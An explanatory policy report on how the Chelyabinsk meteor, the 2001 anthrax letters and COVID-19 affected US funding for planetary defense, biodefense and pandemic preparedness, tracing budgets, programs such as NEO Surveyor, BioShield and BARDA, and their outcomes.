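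People also link the meteor to the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which NASA founded in January 2016 to oversee its work on asteroids and coordinate with other agencies and countries. But this was almost three years after the explosion, outside Birkland's usual two-year window, and the office has a more direct cause. NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* explains that in September 2014 the inspector general recommended organizing the asteroid search more formally, after finding that only one full-time employee ran it. That recommendation gave NASA officials the justification they needed to create the office. Chelyabinsk may have made them more receptive, but the inspector general does not claim this.

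Unlike Dreier, NASA OIG attributes the growth of the search before 2014 to the 2005 mandate from Congress. The mandate alone is a weak explanation, since the search budget stayed tiny for five years afterwards. It may have mattered more later, once the White House was willing to ask for money and could point to a legal obligation that NASA was failing to meet.

The case for an indirect effect is somewhat better for NEO Surveyor. The astronomer Amy Mainzer, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had spent years developing the telescope under the name NEOCam. It competed several times to become one of NASA's smaller planetary missions and reached the final stage, but it was never selected, partly because a telescope built mainly to find dangerous asteroids was at a disadvantage against missions designed purely for science. According to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses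 NEO Surveyor*, the project was able to move forward because of a 2019 endorsement from the National Academies and the enthusiasm of NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine. NASA adopted the telescope in September 2019. In a speech that April, Bridenstine had used Chelyabinsk to argue that such explosions are less rare than people think. The meteor was thus part of a key supporter's case, although the telescope had been designed and had advocates before the meteor struck.

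Chelyabinsk gave NASA's planetary defense budget limited protection at most. In 2021 the White House planned to request $174.2 million for NEO Surveyor in FY2023. The request it released in March 2022 was for $39.9 million, 77% less, even though NASA was seeking its largest science budget ever. Mainzer called the cut "a complete shock" and said the project had no technical difficulties. Pam Melroy, NASA's deputy administrator, said the agency had to set priorities. NASA then had to replan the mission. NASA OIG reported that the expected launch moved from 2026 to 2028 and the estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

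### What the money bought

With the larger budget, astronomers identified more than 26,000 near-Earth objects between September 2014 and April 2025, bringing the total to more than 38,000, according to NASA OIG. They had found about 24% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2014 and about 45% by April 2025, half of the 90% that NASA was supposed to reach by 2020. Once the NEO Surveyor telescope starts work, NASA should reach that target within 10 to 12 years. Mainzer estimates that it would take decades without the telescope.

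DART tested whether people could change the path of an asteroid headed for the Earth. In September 2022 it hit Dimorphos, a moon of the asteroid Didymos, and shortened the moon's orbit around Didymos by about half an hour. Dimorphos is about 150 meters across, far larger than the Chelyabinsk asteroid, and never threatened the Earth.

Little of this would have helped the people of Chelyabinsk. The asteroid that exploded there was about an eighth of the width of the objects in NASA's target, so even a complete survey of those objects would have missed it. Smaller asteroids are much more numerous and harder to see. In December 2018, one exploded over the Bering Sea with about 40% of the energy of the Chelyabinsk meteor, and SpaceNews reported that nobody noticed at first. It came to light only when it appeared on a list of fireballs detected by military satellites. The increase in funding mainly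 served the goal that Congress had set in 2005. That goal is sensible, since larger asteroids can do far more damage, but the increase is hard to describe as a response to the kind of event people had just seen.

NASA also added few people to manage the work. In 2014, when the program had $40.5 million, one executive ran it. By May 2025 the budget was several times larger, but the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had only one full-time civil servant, one contractor and some part-time help. NASA OIG concluded that the situation it had criticized in 2014 largely remained. Staff at two observatories told its auditors that putting off maintenance had affected their ability to find and track asteroids. One observatory needed to replace two old cameras.

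A small office can manage large contracts if laboratories do most of the technical work. But the inspector general found that the staff shortage made it harder to write long-range plans and argue for resources, so the shortage may also affect the program's future funding.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid perhaps 40 to 90 meters across. As astronomers refined its orbit, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to about 3% on 18 February 2025. Within a week, new observations had reduced the figure to almost zero. The alarm made headlines around the world. Nobody was hurt, unlike at Chelyabinsk, and the warning lasted for weeks, whereas the 1998 scare over 1997 XF11 lasted a day.

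About three months later, the White House published its detailed FY2026 request, which included $304.2 million for planetary defense. That was 2.5% more than NASA had spent in FY2024, an increase smaller than inflation. All of the increase was for NEO Surveyor, which NASA had approved long before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4. NASA's figures imply that the rest of the program would have shrunk from $41.0 million to $37.9 million. The White House also wanted to end OSIRIS-APEX, a mission to send an existing spacecraft to the asteroid Apophis.

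In January 2026, Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested. If the alarm affected funding anywhere, it was probably here, but there are other explanations. The telescope was in the most expensive phase of its development, and in June 2025 the inspector general had urged NASA to give it stable funding. Congress also rejected almost all of the cuts that the White House had proposed for NASA that year (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*), so it would probably have protected the telescope without the alarm.

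The FY2027 request was the first that NASA could prepare entirely after the alarm. It included $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, about $22 million less than NASA had projected a year earlier. The alarm may have helped the telescope's supporters in private, but no budget line shows a clear effect.

### Will the increase last?

The planetary defense program easily passes the test of persistence so far. Its FY2024 budget was nearly eleven times its FY2013 budget after inflation. According to figures from the Congressional Research Service (2026), the program's budget more than doubled between FY2023 and FY2024, even as funding for planetary science as a whole, which includes the program, fell 14%.

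The FY2014 increase, which followed the meteor, does less well on this test. The search received $40.5 million that year, and in FY2024 everything in the program except NEO Surveyor received $41.0 million. Prices had risen by about a third, so the FY2024 money bought about a quarter less than the FY2014 budget, though still about 50% more than the FY2013 search budget. The rest of the growth since then depends on spacecraft, whose budgets fall once NASA has built and launched them.

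In 2019 Dreier described DART and the telescope as the first two in an ongoing series of planetary defense missions. The National Academies recommended a third in 2022, a spacecraft that NASA could send quickly to inspect a newly discovered asteroid. But NASA OIG reported that, as of June 2025, NASA had no mission to find or deflect asteroids planned after NEO Surveyor. NASA projected that planetary defense spending would drop from $346.3 million in FY2027 to $81.0 million in FY2028. Congress can change that amount, and even $81 million would be well above the FY2013 level after inflation, though much of it would go to finishing and operating NEO Surveyor.

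The FY2027 budget was still unsettled in mid-November 2026. The House committee's bill would give the telescope the $283.7 million that the White House requested but cut NASA science as a whole by 17%. Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that senators wanted $7.43 billion for science, slightly more than in FY2026. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and The Planetary Society, in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), expected the new Congress to make the final decision.

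The next asteroid to attract wide attention will probably be Apophis, which is larger than the Empire State Building. It will miss the Earth by less than 20,000 miles in April 2029 and be visible without a telescope. Astronomers have known the date for years, so NASA has had plenty of time to prepare. The White House requested nothing in FY2027 for OSIRIS-APEX, NASA's mission to study Apophis. Congress had kept the mission going with $19.9 million the year before, and the House committee's bill would give it $20 million.

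## How did the 2001 anthrax letters change US biodefense, and what did the money buy?

NASA's planetary defense budget took decades to reach about $300 million a year, while annual US spending on defense against biological attacks grew by more than $4 billion between FY2001 and FY2003. Many accounts attribute this increase to the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, but the 11 September attacks, which came just before the letters, are another obvious possible cause.

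Investigators recovered four letters. Two were postmarked 18 September and went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the New York Post. The other two, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Doctors confirmed the first case, in a Florida photo editor who died, on 4 October. By then nine people had caught anthrax, and doctors had misdiagnosed the earlier cases.

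*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven people had inhalational anthrax and 11 had skin infections. Five of those with inhalational anthrax died, including a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut with no known link to any target. Twelve of the 22 worked as mail handlers. Leonard Cole's 2011 review for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center reports that at least 30,000 people needed preventive antibiotics.

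The letters closely fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and they endangered the people who write the federal budget. On 15 October, staff in Daschle's office opened a letter addressed to him. Of 625 people tested after possible exposure in the building, 28 had spores in their noses. The building stayed closed for three months, and hundreds of congressional aides took antibiotics, according to Roll Call's *Pharmaceuticals*.

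### What existed before October 2001

The US government had begun preparing for such an attack six years earlier. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Investigators learned that the cult had also tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. In 1996 Congress passed a law to train emergency crews in large American cities to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

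President Clinton also took a personal interest, reportedly in part because of *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about a biological attack on New York. In 1998 he asked Congress for money to stockpile drugs and vaccines. By the end of 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a national pharmaceutical stockpile and a network of laboratories that could test for anthrax. Within weeks of the first diagnosis in 2001, investigators were testing samples by the network's standard procedures and sending out drugs from the stockpile, as Jernigan and colleagues describe.

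The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had no biodefense research grants in FY1996. By FY2001 it had 95, worth $27 million, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

In June 2001, former senior officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise simulating a smallpox attack on the United States. Former senator Sam Nunn played the President. Vaccine ran short, and the simulated epidemic was still spreading when the exercise ended. The exercise gave specialists a vivid way to explain the danger, but it hardly had time to influence a budget before September.

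Biodefense already had experts, working programs and some political support before the 2001 attacks. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes federal preparedness spending as "already rising" before the Bush administration increased it in FY2002. Without the attacks, spending would probably have kept growing from a low base.

### How much did spending grow?

The best-known totals differ because they count different spending. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* counts military and civilian programs at eleven departments and agencies. The other long series, from a research center in Baltimore, covers civilian biodefense, meaning non-military spending to detect, prevent or treat the effects of a biological attack. Its later figures come from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense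 Funding, FY2013-FY2014*.

The table also shows NIAID's own figures for its biodefense research. The amounts for FY2007 to FY2009 in the first column come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | All agencies | Civilian biodefense | NIAID biodefense research |
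|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 414 | 42 |
| 2002 (letters in September and October 2001) | 4,970 | n/a | 187 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | n/a | 1,162 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | n/a | 1,600 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 7,647 (estimate) | 1,658 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 5,840 | 1,664 (estimate) |
| 2007 | 6,228 | 5,486 | n/a |
| 2008 | 6,459 (estimate) | 5,455 | n/a |
| 2009 | 8,973 (request) | 8,176 | n/a |
| 2010 | n/a | 5,654 | n/a |
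| 2011 | n/a | 5,734 | n/a |
| 2012 | n/a | 5,560 | n/a |
| 2013 | n/a | 5,857 (estimate) | n/a |
| 2014 | n/a | 6,693 (request) | n/a |

The two totals for FY2001 differ mostly because the wider count includes the Defense Department ($734 million) and the Postal Service ($175 million). Without them, the wider count falls to $418 million, almost the same as the civilian one. The same subtraction for FY2005 leaves $7.67 billion, again close to the civilian figure. Some accounts put total FY2001 spending at about $700 million. That is less than the wider count gives for the Defense Department alone, so they must use a narrower definition of military biodefense.

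Even the FY2001 figure may include some of the response to the letters. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, before anyone had diagnosed a case, but the Postal Service had little reason to spend $175 million on biodefense before then. The accounts probably assign later emergency money to FY2001.

The size of the increase depends on which spending is counted. Civilian biodefense spending rose about eighteenfold from FY2001 to FY2005, while spending by all agencies rose about sevenfold. Both FY2005 totals include roughly $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, which the government could spend over several years. Without that money, the civilian increase is about twelvefold.

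The $6.69 billion for FY2014 was a request, and much of the increase over FY2013 was for building a laboratory to study animal diseases. It also includes $1.16 billion from the Defense Department, most of which the early civilian figures seem to have left out. The $5.86 billion for FY2013 is closer to a normal year's funding.

In a review for the Combating Terrorism Center, Cole reports that NIAID's funding for biodefense research grew from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. NIAID's own figures support the $1.6 billion but show $42 million for FY2001. The $200 million is probably a rounded figure for FY2002, which began three days before the first anthrax diagnosis. Funding grew 38-fold in three years on NIAID's figures and eightfold on Cole's.

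### The letters or September 11?

Roll Call credits the letters with prompting Congress to pass four laws. The first, in 2002, tightened the tracking of food and drugs. Another created Project BioShield in 2004. The other two, passed by the end of 2006, founded an agency to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for biological, chemical or nuclear emergencies) and protected their makers from lawsuits. NIAID received much of the new biodefense money and attributed it to both the letters and the attacks of 11 September.

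For the first part of the increase, the order of events helps separate the effect of the anthrax letters from that of the September 11 attacks. Congress approved $40 billion in emergency funding on 14 September 2001, three weeks before the first anthrax diagnosis, but left much of it to be allocated by a later law. By the time the President signed that law on 10 January 2002, five people had died of anthrax and senators had lost the use of their offices. *Giants on Clay Feet* reports that the law included $2.9 billion for bioterrorism, of which $1.1 billion was for things such as disease surveillance and hospital capacity. A White House chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, shows biodefense spending at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rising from $294 million in 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002.

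It seems likely that the 11 September attacks explain why so much emergency money was available and that the letters explain why so much of it went to biodefense. Five deaths from the letters alone would probably not have led to a $40 billion fund. The hijackings alone would surely have led to more spending against terrorism, but airports and intelligence agencies would have had a stronger claim to it than biodefense.

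The FY2003 budget fits the same explanation. The White House normally settles its budget request in late autumn, and in late autumn 2001 investigators were still finding new cases of anthrax. NIAID received about $1.5 billion in new money for FY2003. The institute says the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefense research, and that it would have gone to the Defense Department or the new Department of Homeland Security if NIH had not received it.

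Comparing spending on biological and chemical threats gives a rough check on whether the letters affected budgets separately from the attacks of 11 September. Those attacks made every kind of terrorism seem more likely, while the letters drew attention to biology in particular. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that about 13% of federal health security money in FY2017 went to programs against bioterrorism and about 3% to chemical security and defense, even though Aum Shinrikyo had killed people with a chemical weapon. This gap is consistent with the letters having mattered, but it is weak evidence because vaccines and research laboratories may cost more than chemical defenses.

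Later decisions are harder to trace to the letters. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003, when his administration was also telling the public that Iraq had biological weapons. Congress passed a preparedness law in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina and a scare over avian influenza. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* quotes the law's aim of improving readiness for emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural." The letters had helped create the programs that the law changed, but other events shaped those changes.

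### Money before a plan

Much of the biodefense money came before a detailed plan for spending it, whereas scientists who wanted to search for asteroids had a detailed plan and waited years for the money. CDC could expand the existing stockpile and laboratory network, but NIAID only began assembling experts to write a biodefense research strategy in February 2002, when the White House was already asking Congress for the funds.

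That October, NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, set a goal for the institute to produce a vaccine, a treatment and an adjuvant (a substance that strengthens a vaccine) for each of about two dozen diseases within ten years. Many experts thought the target unrealistic. Six years later, *Scientific American*'s *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reported that no company was making any of these products commercially. One scientist, speaking anonymously, told the magazine that Fauci had said the administration demanded the goal, and that he had agreed so that the work would not go to another department.

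NIH also planned new high-containment laboratories, where scientists handle dangerous germs behind special barriers, without first working out how much space it needed. By April 2004 it had announced that it would build 20 times as much space as it already had for the most dangerous germs. According to Scientific American, John La Montagne, then NIAID's deputy director, admitted that without such an estimate he could not say whether the country needed six times as much space or a hundred times as much.

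The letters are a partial exception to Cairney and Zahariadis's point that a remedy has to be ready in advance. Fear of another attack lasted long enough for the government to design new programs, but it designed them in a hurry.

### Project BioShield and the VaxGen contract

Drug companies have little reason to develop a treatment for a disease that almost nobody catches. Project BioShield tried to solve this by guaranteeing them a customer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for medical countermeasures, and the government could promise to buy a product up to eight years before delivery. The law also let officials authorize emergency use of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved.

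Congress appropriated all of the program's money in the Homeland Security spending law for FY2004 but released it in stages, with about $3.4 billion in FY2004 and FY2005 and the remaining $2.2 billion in FY2009. Sell and Watson warn that these amounts do not show what the program spent each year. The FY2005 and FY2009 peaks in the table above mostly reflect the timing of the releases. The advance funding protected the program from the yearly competition for appropriations, in which other emergency programs often lose their money.

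In the first big contract, the government agreed in 2004 to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had never brought a vaccine or drug to market, and its HIV vaccine had failed the year before. The anthrax vaccine proved unstable, the company missed its deadlines, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006. Cole, in his review for the Combating Terrorism Center, blames the failure on the government's haste to show progress.

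The direct loss was much smaller than $877 million because BioShield's rules mostly paid for finished products, so VaxGen received little of the fund's money. NIH, however, had already given VaxGen nearly $100 million for the project. BioShield's rules also helped explain why the program attracted weak companies. Large drugmakers stayed away, and small ones often ran out of money between basic research and the expensive later stages, such as clinical trials.

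In the same month, five years after the letters, a new law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for late-stage development and purchase of medical countermeasures. BARDA could pay companies in stages as their work advanced. Roll Call reports that Congress created it because of the problems with BioShield, the first response to the letters.

Congress had not fully protected the BioShield fund either. It took back $25 million in 2004 and 2005, and by 2011 about $1.5 billion of the $5.6 billion had gone to other health programs, including work on influenza, or back to the Treasury. When the ten years ended, Congress suggested $2.8 billion for the next five in a 2013 law, the same $560 million a year on average. But the White House asked for only $250 million for FY2014.

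### What is in the stockpile?

The program eventually produced useful medicines. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile, including treatments for anthrax and botulism. ASPR, the part of HHS that runs both BARDA and the stockpile, counts 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances by March 2026 for products BARDA had supported (*Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, 2026). That total includes products for natural diseases as well as defenses against terrorism.

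The government paid the Danish company Bavarian Nordic to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, mainly in case of an attack. In 2022 health workers gave the vaccine, now called JYNNEOS, to people at risk of mpox, a disease related to smallpox that was spreading naturally. ASPR is still replacing the doses used.

The government has to keep paying after a medicine is developed, because stockpiled products expire and it is often their only buyer. BioShield money usually pays for the first purchases, and the stockpile's regular budget then pays for replacements. Two products, one for anthrax and one for botulism, moved to the regular budget in FY2025, and up to eleven more may follow by FY2029. ASPR says that the stockpile's budget has not kept up and that some products may disappear if nobody pays to keep them in production. ASPR has reason to stress such a shortage when it explains its needs to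 Congress, but one-time funding does tend to create this problem.

Other purchases produced less. BioWatch placed air samplers in more than 30 cities to detect anthrax and other germs. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences found in 2010 that the program faced "serious technical and operational challenges." In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, said most of the countermeasures the government wanted did not yet exist. Anthrax was the only priority threat with a rapid diagnostic test.

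No large attack has tested the whole system. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world within five years, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. The commission may have overestimated the threat, defenses or police work may have deterred someone, or the world may have been lucky, and the spending record doesn't show which.

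### More laboratories, and a suspect who worked in one

Laboratories have four safety levels. Level 4 is for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola, which had little or no treatment. Scientists can work on anthrax and plague at level 3. Cole reports that by 2007 the United States had 15 level 4 facilities planned or operating, three times the number operating in 2001.

The figures for level 3 laboratories are much less certain. Cole's review for the Combating Terrorism Center gives estimates of 20 before the letters and between 200 and 1,400 or more ten years later. Even the lowest later estimate is a tenfold increase. Some counts treat every level 3 room in an institution as a separate laboratory, while others count the whole institution once. No national authority could impose a single counting method or security standard.

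In 2007 Keith Rhodes of the GAO told Congress that "we are at greater risk today" of an epidemic because laboratories had multiplied without proper oversight. One concern was a laboratory accident.

In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the person who had mailed the anthrax. Ivins had worked on the disease for decades at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the evidence, which was circumstantial. About 100 other scientists had access to the strain he managed. The FBI had earlier pursued a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. The Justice Department still considers Ivins the sole culprit.

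If the FBI was right, someone who worked in biodefense sent the anthrax letters. The government responded to the letters by greatly expanding biodefense, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs. Cole cites estimates that about 700 people worked with the most closely regulated germs and toxins shortly before the letters, and more than 14,000 by 2008. With twenty times as many people, screening and supervision would have to make each one 95% less likely to attempt an attack to keep the total insider risk the same.

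That arithmetic assumes that new workers are about as risky as the old ones and have similar access, and both assumptions may be wrong. Ivins was a respected veteran, and a virologist who knew him told Scientific American that psychological screening probably wouldn't have caught him. A panel later found that he already had a diagnosable mental illness when he started the job in 1980, so a review of his records might have caught him. More researchers can also produce better vaccines and faster diagnosis, which reduce the harm from any attack. Cole thinks it is "overwrought" to claim that the expansion made the country less safe overall.

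Even if Ivins did not mail the letters, a program that needs live anthrax for research must still trust some people not to misuse it. The government chose the scale of its new laboratories years before the FBI named a suspect, when officials were thinking mostly of foreign terrorists.

### The microbiologists' protest

In March 2005, the journal *Science* published an open letter to the director of NIH from 758 microbiologists. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized it. The signers said biodefense was drawing money and people away from research that mattered more for public health. They compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with those since 2001. Grants that mentioned the main potential biological weapons had risen from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes had dropped from 627 to 457, and those for the harmless microbes that biologists use as models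 from 490 to 289.

NIAID replied that the signers had looked at only four of the panels that reviewed grant applications, although as many as 30 handled research on how bacteria work. It said they had also compared a five-year period with one of a little over four years. According to NIAID, its spending outside biodefense had risen by more than 50% between FY2000 and FY2005. It also argued that the biodefense money was extra, so turning it down would not have given microbiologists that money for other work.

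The last argument is strong, because the signers had no evidence that Congress would have paid for ordinary microbiology instead. But NIAID's table gives the critics some support. Between FY2003 and FY2005, its research grants outside biodefense fell from 3,478 to an estimated 3,280, while its biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the decline to the rising cost of each grant and a flatter budget. A general expansion of NIH that had begun before the letters also accounted for much of the earlier growth.

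The way NIAID labeled its spending makes the comparison even harder. After 2002, it paid for studies of anthrax and plague with biodefense money, which freed general funds for other microbes. It also used biodefense money for tuberculosis, salmonella and influenza. *The Scientist* published both sides' data, and Miller concluded in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* that it was "certainly not a clear picture."

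### How little went to prevention?

Most of the money prepared the country to detect an attack or treat its victims. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that $874 million of the $48.3 billion it counted for FY2001 to FY2008, or 1.8%, went to efforts to stop states or terrorists from getting biological weapons. About 90% of that went to cooperation with other countries, mostly former Soviet states, where it helped secure germ collections and find peaceful work for weapons scientists. The rest paid for export controls and for regulating who may possess dangerous germs.

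Spending on prevention grew from $40 million in FY2001 to $116 million in FY2005, but the rest of the budget grew faster, so prevention's share fell from about 3% to little more than 1%. The organization that produced these figures wants more international arms control. A small share does not prove that the government neglected prevention, because rules and inspections cost less than vaccines and the figures exclude most intelligence work against terrorists. Still, the government was spending far more on new laboratories than on keeping existing germs from people who might misuse them.

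Later official figures show a similar pattern. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) says that prevention made up 6% of the FY2023 request, but its table lists $264 million out of $11.3 billion, which is 2.3%. About a quarter of the money in the table has no category, so the true share could be higher.

### Why the budget lasted

No one has repeated the anthrax attack, and the public fear it caused faded long ago. Yet annual civilian biodefense spending, excluding BioShield, stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion from FY2006 to FY2013. Inflation reduced its value by about 13% over that period, but even without the Defense Department's share, it was more than eight times its FY2001 level, adjusted for inflation.

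The main reason seems to be that most of the money also served other purposes. Sell and Watson classed 12% of the FY2014 request, $835 million, as purely for biodefense. The other 88% was for programs that could also help with natural epidemics, other disasters or basic science. A legislator who doubted that terrorists would use anthrax could still want better hospitals or a flu vaccine.

Spending on programs solely for biodefense fell from $671 million in FY2006 to an estimated $517 million in FY2013, a 23% drop before adjusting for inflation, while spending on programs with several uses rose 3%. Agencies merged some biodefense programs into broader ones during these years, so part of the shift may reflect relabeling rather than a real change in spending.

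Having several uses didn't protect every program's budget. The FY2014 request would have left CDC's preparedness grants to states and cities 30% below their FY2002 level, and a program for hospitals 46% below its FY2006 level. NIAID's research funding was steadier, at least according to Cole. Universities and laboratories apply for research grants every year and notice at once if the money shrinks. Fewer people defend a hospital's spare capacity between emergencies, because nobody is using it.

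SARS in 2003, avian influenza a little later and the 2009 influenza pandemic each gave officials another reason to fund vaccines and surveillance. BARDA started a program for new antibiotics in 2010 and had awarded $959 million through it by 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. The letters helped build programs that officials could then justify by pointing to each new outbreak, so it is harder to credit the letters with all of today's budget.

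### The budget up to 2026

The civilian series cannot be extended directly to the present because later counts use broader or narrower definitions. From FY2015, the Baltimore center moved toward counting "health security," which includes defense against nuclear and chemical attacks as well as pandemics. Watson and Watson put this at $12.9 billion in FY2017, almost $800 million less than in FY2016. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) gives the FY2019 request. The Office of Management and Budget made its own count for FY2022 and FY2023, and ASPR has figures for medical countermeasures at HHS.

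| Fiscal year | Amount ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| 2014 (request) | 6.7 | civilian biodefense |
| 2017 (estimate) | 12.9 | health security, including nuclear and chemical threats |
| 2019 (request) | 13.6 | health security, including nuclear and chemical threats |
| 2022 (enacted) | 12.1 | biodefense and pandemic preparedness in 16 departments and agencies |
| 2023 (request) | 11.3 | biodefense and pandemic preparedness in 16 departments and agencies |
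| 2025 (enacted) | 6.7 | medical countermeasures at HHS |
| 2026 (request) | 6.7 | medical countermeasures at HHS |

These figures do not show that spending doubled after FY2014 or halved after FY2023. The FY2022 figure excludes emergency COVID-19 money but includes some extra work HHS did during the Omicron wave. The FY2025 and FY2026 figures leave out whole departments, including Defense and Homeland Security.

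HHS has always received most of the civilian biodefense money. Its biodefense budget was $4.1 billion in FY2006, or about $6.6 billion in 2025 prices, close to the $6.7 billion it had for medical countermeasures in FY2025. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the newer one leaves out some preparedness work and includes more spending on natural diseases, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, there is no sign in these figures that spending has fallen back to near its 2001 level, when HHS had about $300 million for biodefense.

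The purpose of the money has changed more than the amount. ASPR estimates that HHS agencies need $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from FY2025 to FY2029, about twice what they would get if funding stayed at the level of the FY2026 request. The agencies made this estimate without weighing it against other demands on the budget. Pandemic influenza accounts for the largest share of any single threat, while anthrax accounts for $1.4 billion, or about 2%.

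## Why did COVID-19 bring so much emergency money and so little lasting preparedness funding?

Biodefense spending stayed high for more than a decade after the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Congress provided far more money in response to COVID-19, which killed about 1.2 million Americans, but little of it went into the regular budgets that pay for preparedness between emergencies. Public health specialists call this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect, a phrase a World Bank working group used in the title of its 2017 report on how countries could pay for preparedness.

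### Ebola, Zika and the years before COVID-19

Congress gave the CDC a large one-time sum during each of three earlier epidemics. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

| Epidemic | First emergency law | Emergency money for CDC |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | June 2009 | $0.6 billion for its own response and $1.4 billion for state and local grants |
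| Ebola | December 2014 | $1.77 billion |
| Zika | September 2016 | $0.39 billion |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | $25.2 billion, plus more than $40 billion in grants it managed for HHS |

CDC's core budget covers most of its regular work but not separate programs such as free vaccines for children. From FY2011 to FY2021, it stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion a year, not adjusted for inflation.

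Emergency money could also be slow to arrive. In February 2016 the Obama administration asked for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season.

These delays led Congress to create a reserve at CDC in 2018. HHS had been unable to use the main federal disaster fund for H1N1, Ebola or Zika, and its own emergency fund was practically empty (in 2026 it held $56,508). HHS can use the CDC reserve as soon as it declares an infectious disease emergency or judges that a serious one may be about to start, but the reserve began with only $50 million. Its creation fits O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open after several events rather than one.

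HealthLeaders reports that public health experts asked Congress for hundreds of millions of additional dollars in 2018 and 2019, testifying that many of the programs created after 11 September had shrunk to dangerously low levels. In 2019 Congress renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the 2006 law that authorizes BARDA and most other federal preparedness programs, but it did not provide the extra money. In 1994 the asteroid search also had a legal mandate but lacked the appropriation.

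### What the COVID-19 money paid for

The first COVID-19 spending bill, which provided $8.3 billion, mostly for public health, became law on 6 March 2020, two days after its introduction in the House. The CARES Act, worth about $2 trillion, followed three weeks later. The Government Accountability Office puts the total for all the relief laws at about $4.6 trillion, most of it for households, businesses, and state and local governments.

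DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August 2020. These laws provided economic relief, paid for testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programs. None was meant to prevent a similar crisis. Congress did adjust some programs. For example, it changed the terms of its small business loans after owners complained about how they could spend the money. These changes improved its response to the current pandemic, but the study found no sign yet of reforms aimed at the next one.

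Spending on response and preparedness overlaps. For example, a state laboratory equipped to test for COVID-19 can later test for other diseases. Some of the money was also explicitly meant for long-term use. The American Rescue Plan, which Congress passed in March 2021, included roughly $3.5 billion for public health workers and modern data systems. CDC combined this with regular funds to create a grant program through which it expects to give 107 health departments $5 billion over five years.

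That $3.5 billion is about 5% of the roughly $65 billion that Congress gave CDC or that CDC managed for HHS. The share for preparedness is actually higher, because the same law paid for other general improvements, but most of the money clearly went to fighting COVID-19. The preparedness money was also a one-time sum. The grants end on 30 November 2027, and the Congressional Research Service warns that health departments may then have no money to pay the people they hired.

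### The $65 billion plan

In September 2021 the White House published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan that would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. More than a third of the money would have gone to vaccines. The plan called for the country to be able to design, test and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Eric Lander, the President's science adviser, compared the effort to the Apollo program.

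The administration hoped to start with at least $15 billion in the Build Back Better bill, which also covered child care and climate, among other things. The House passed a version with a smaller sum, but the bill died after Senator Joe Manchin refused to support it in December 2021. Democrats instead passed a narrower law the following summer, the Inflation Reduction Act, which did not fund the plan.

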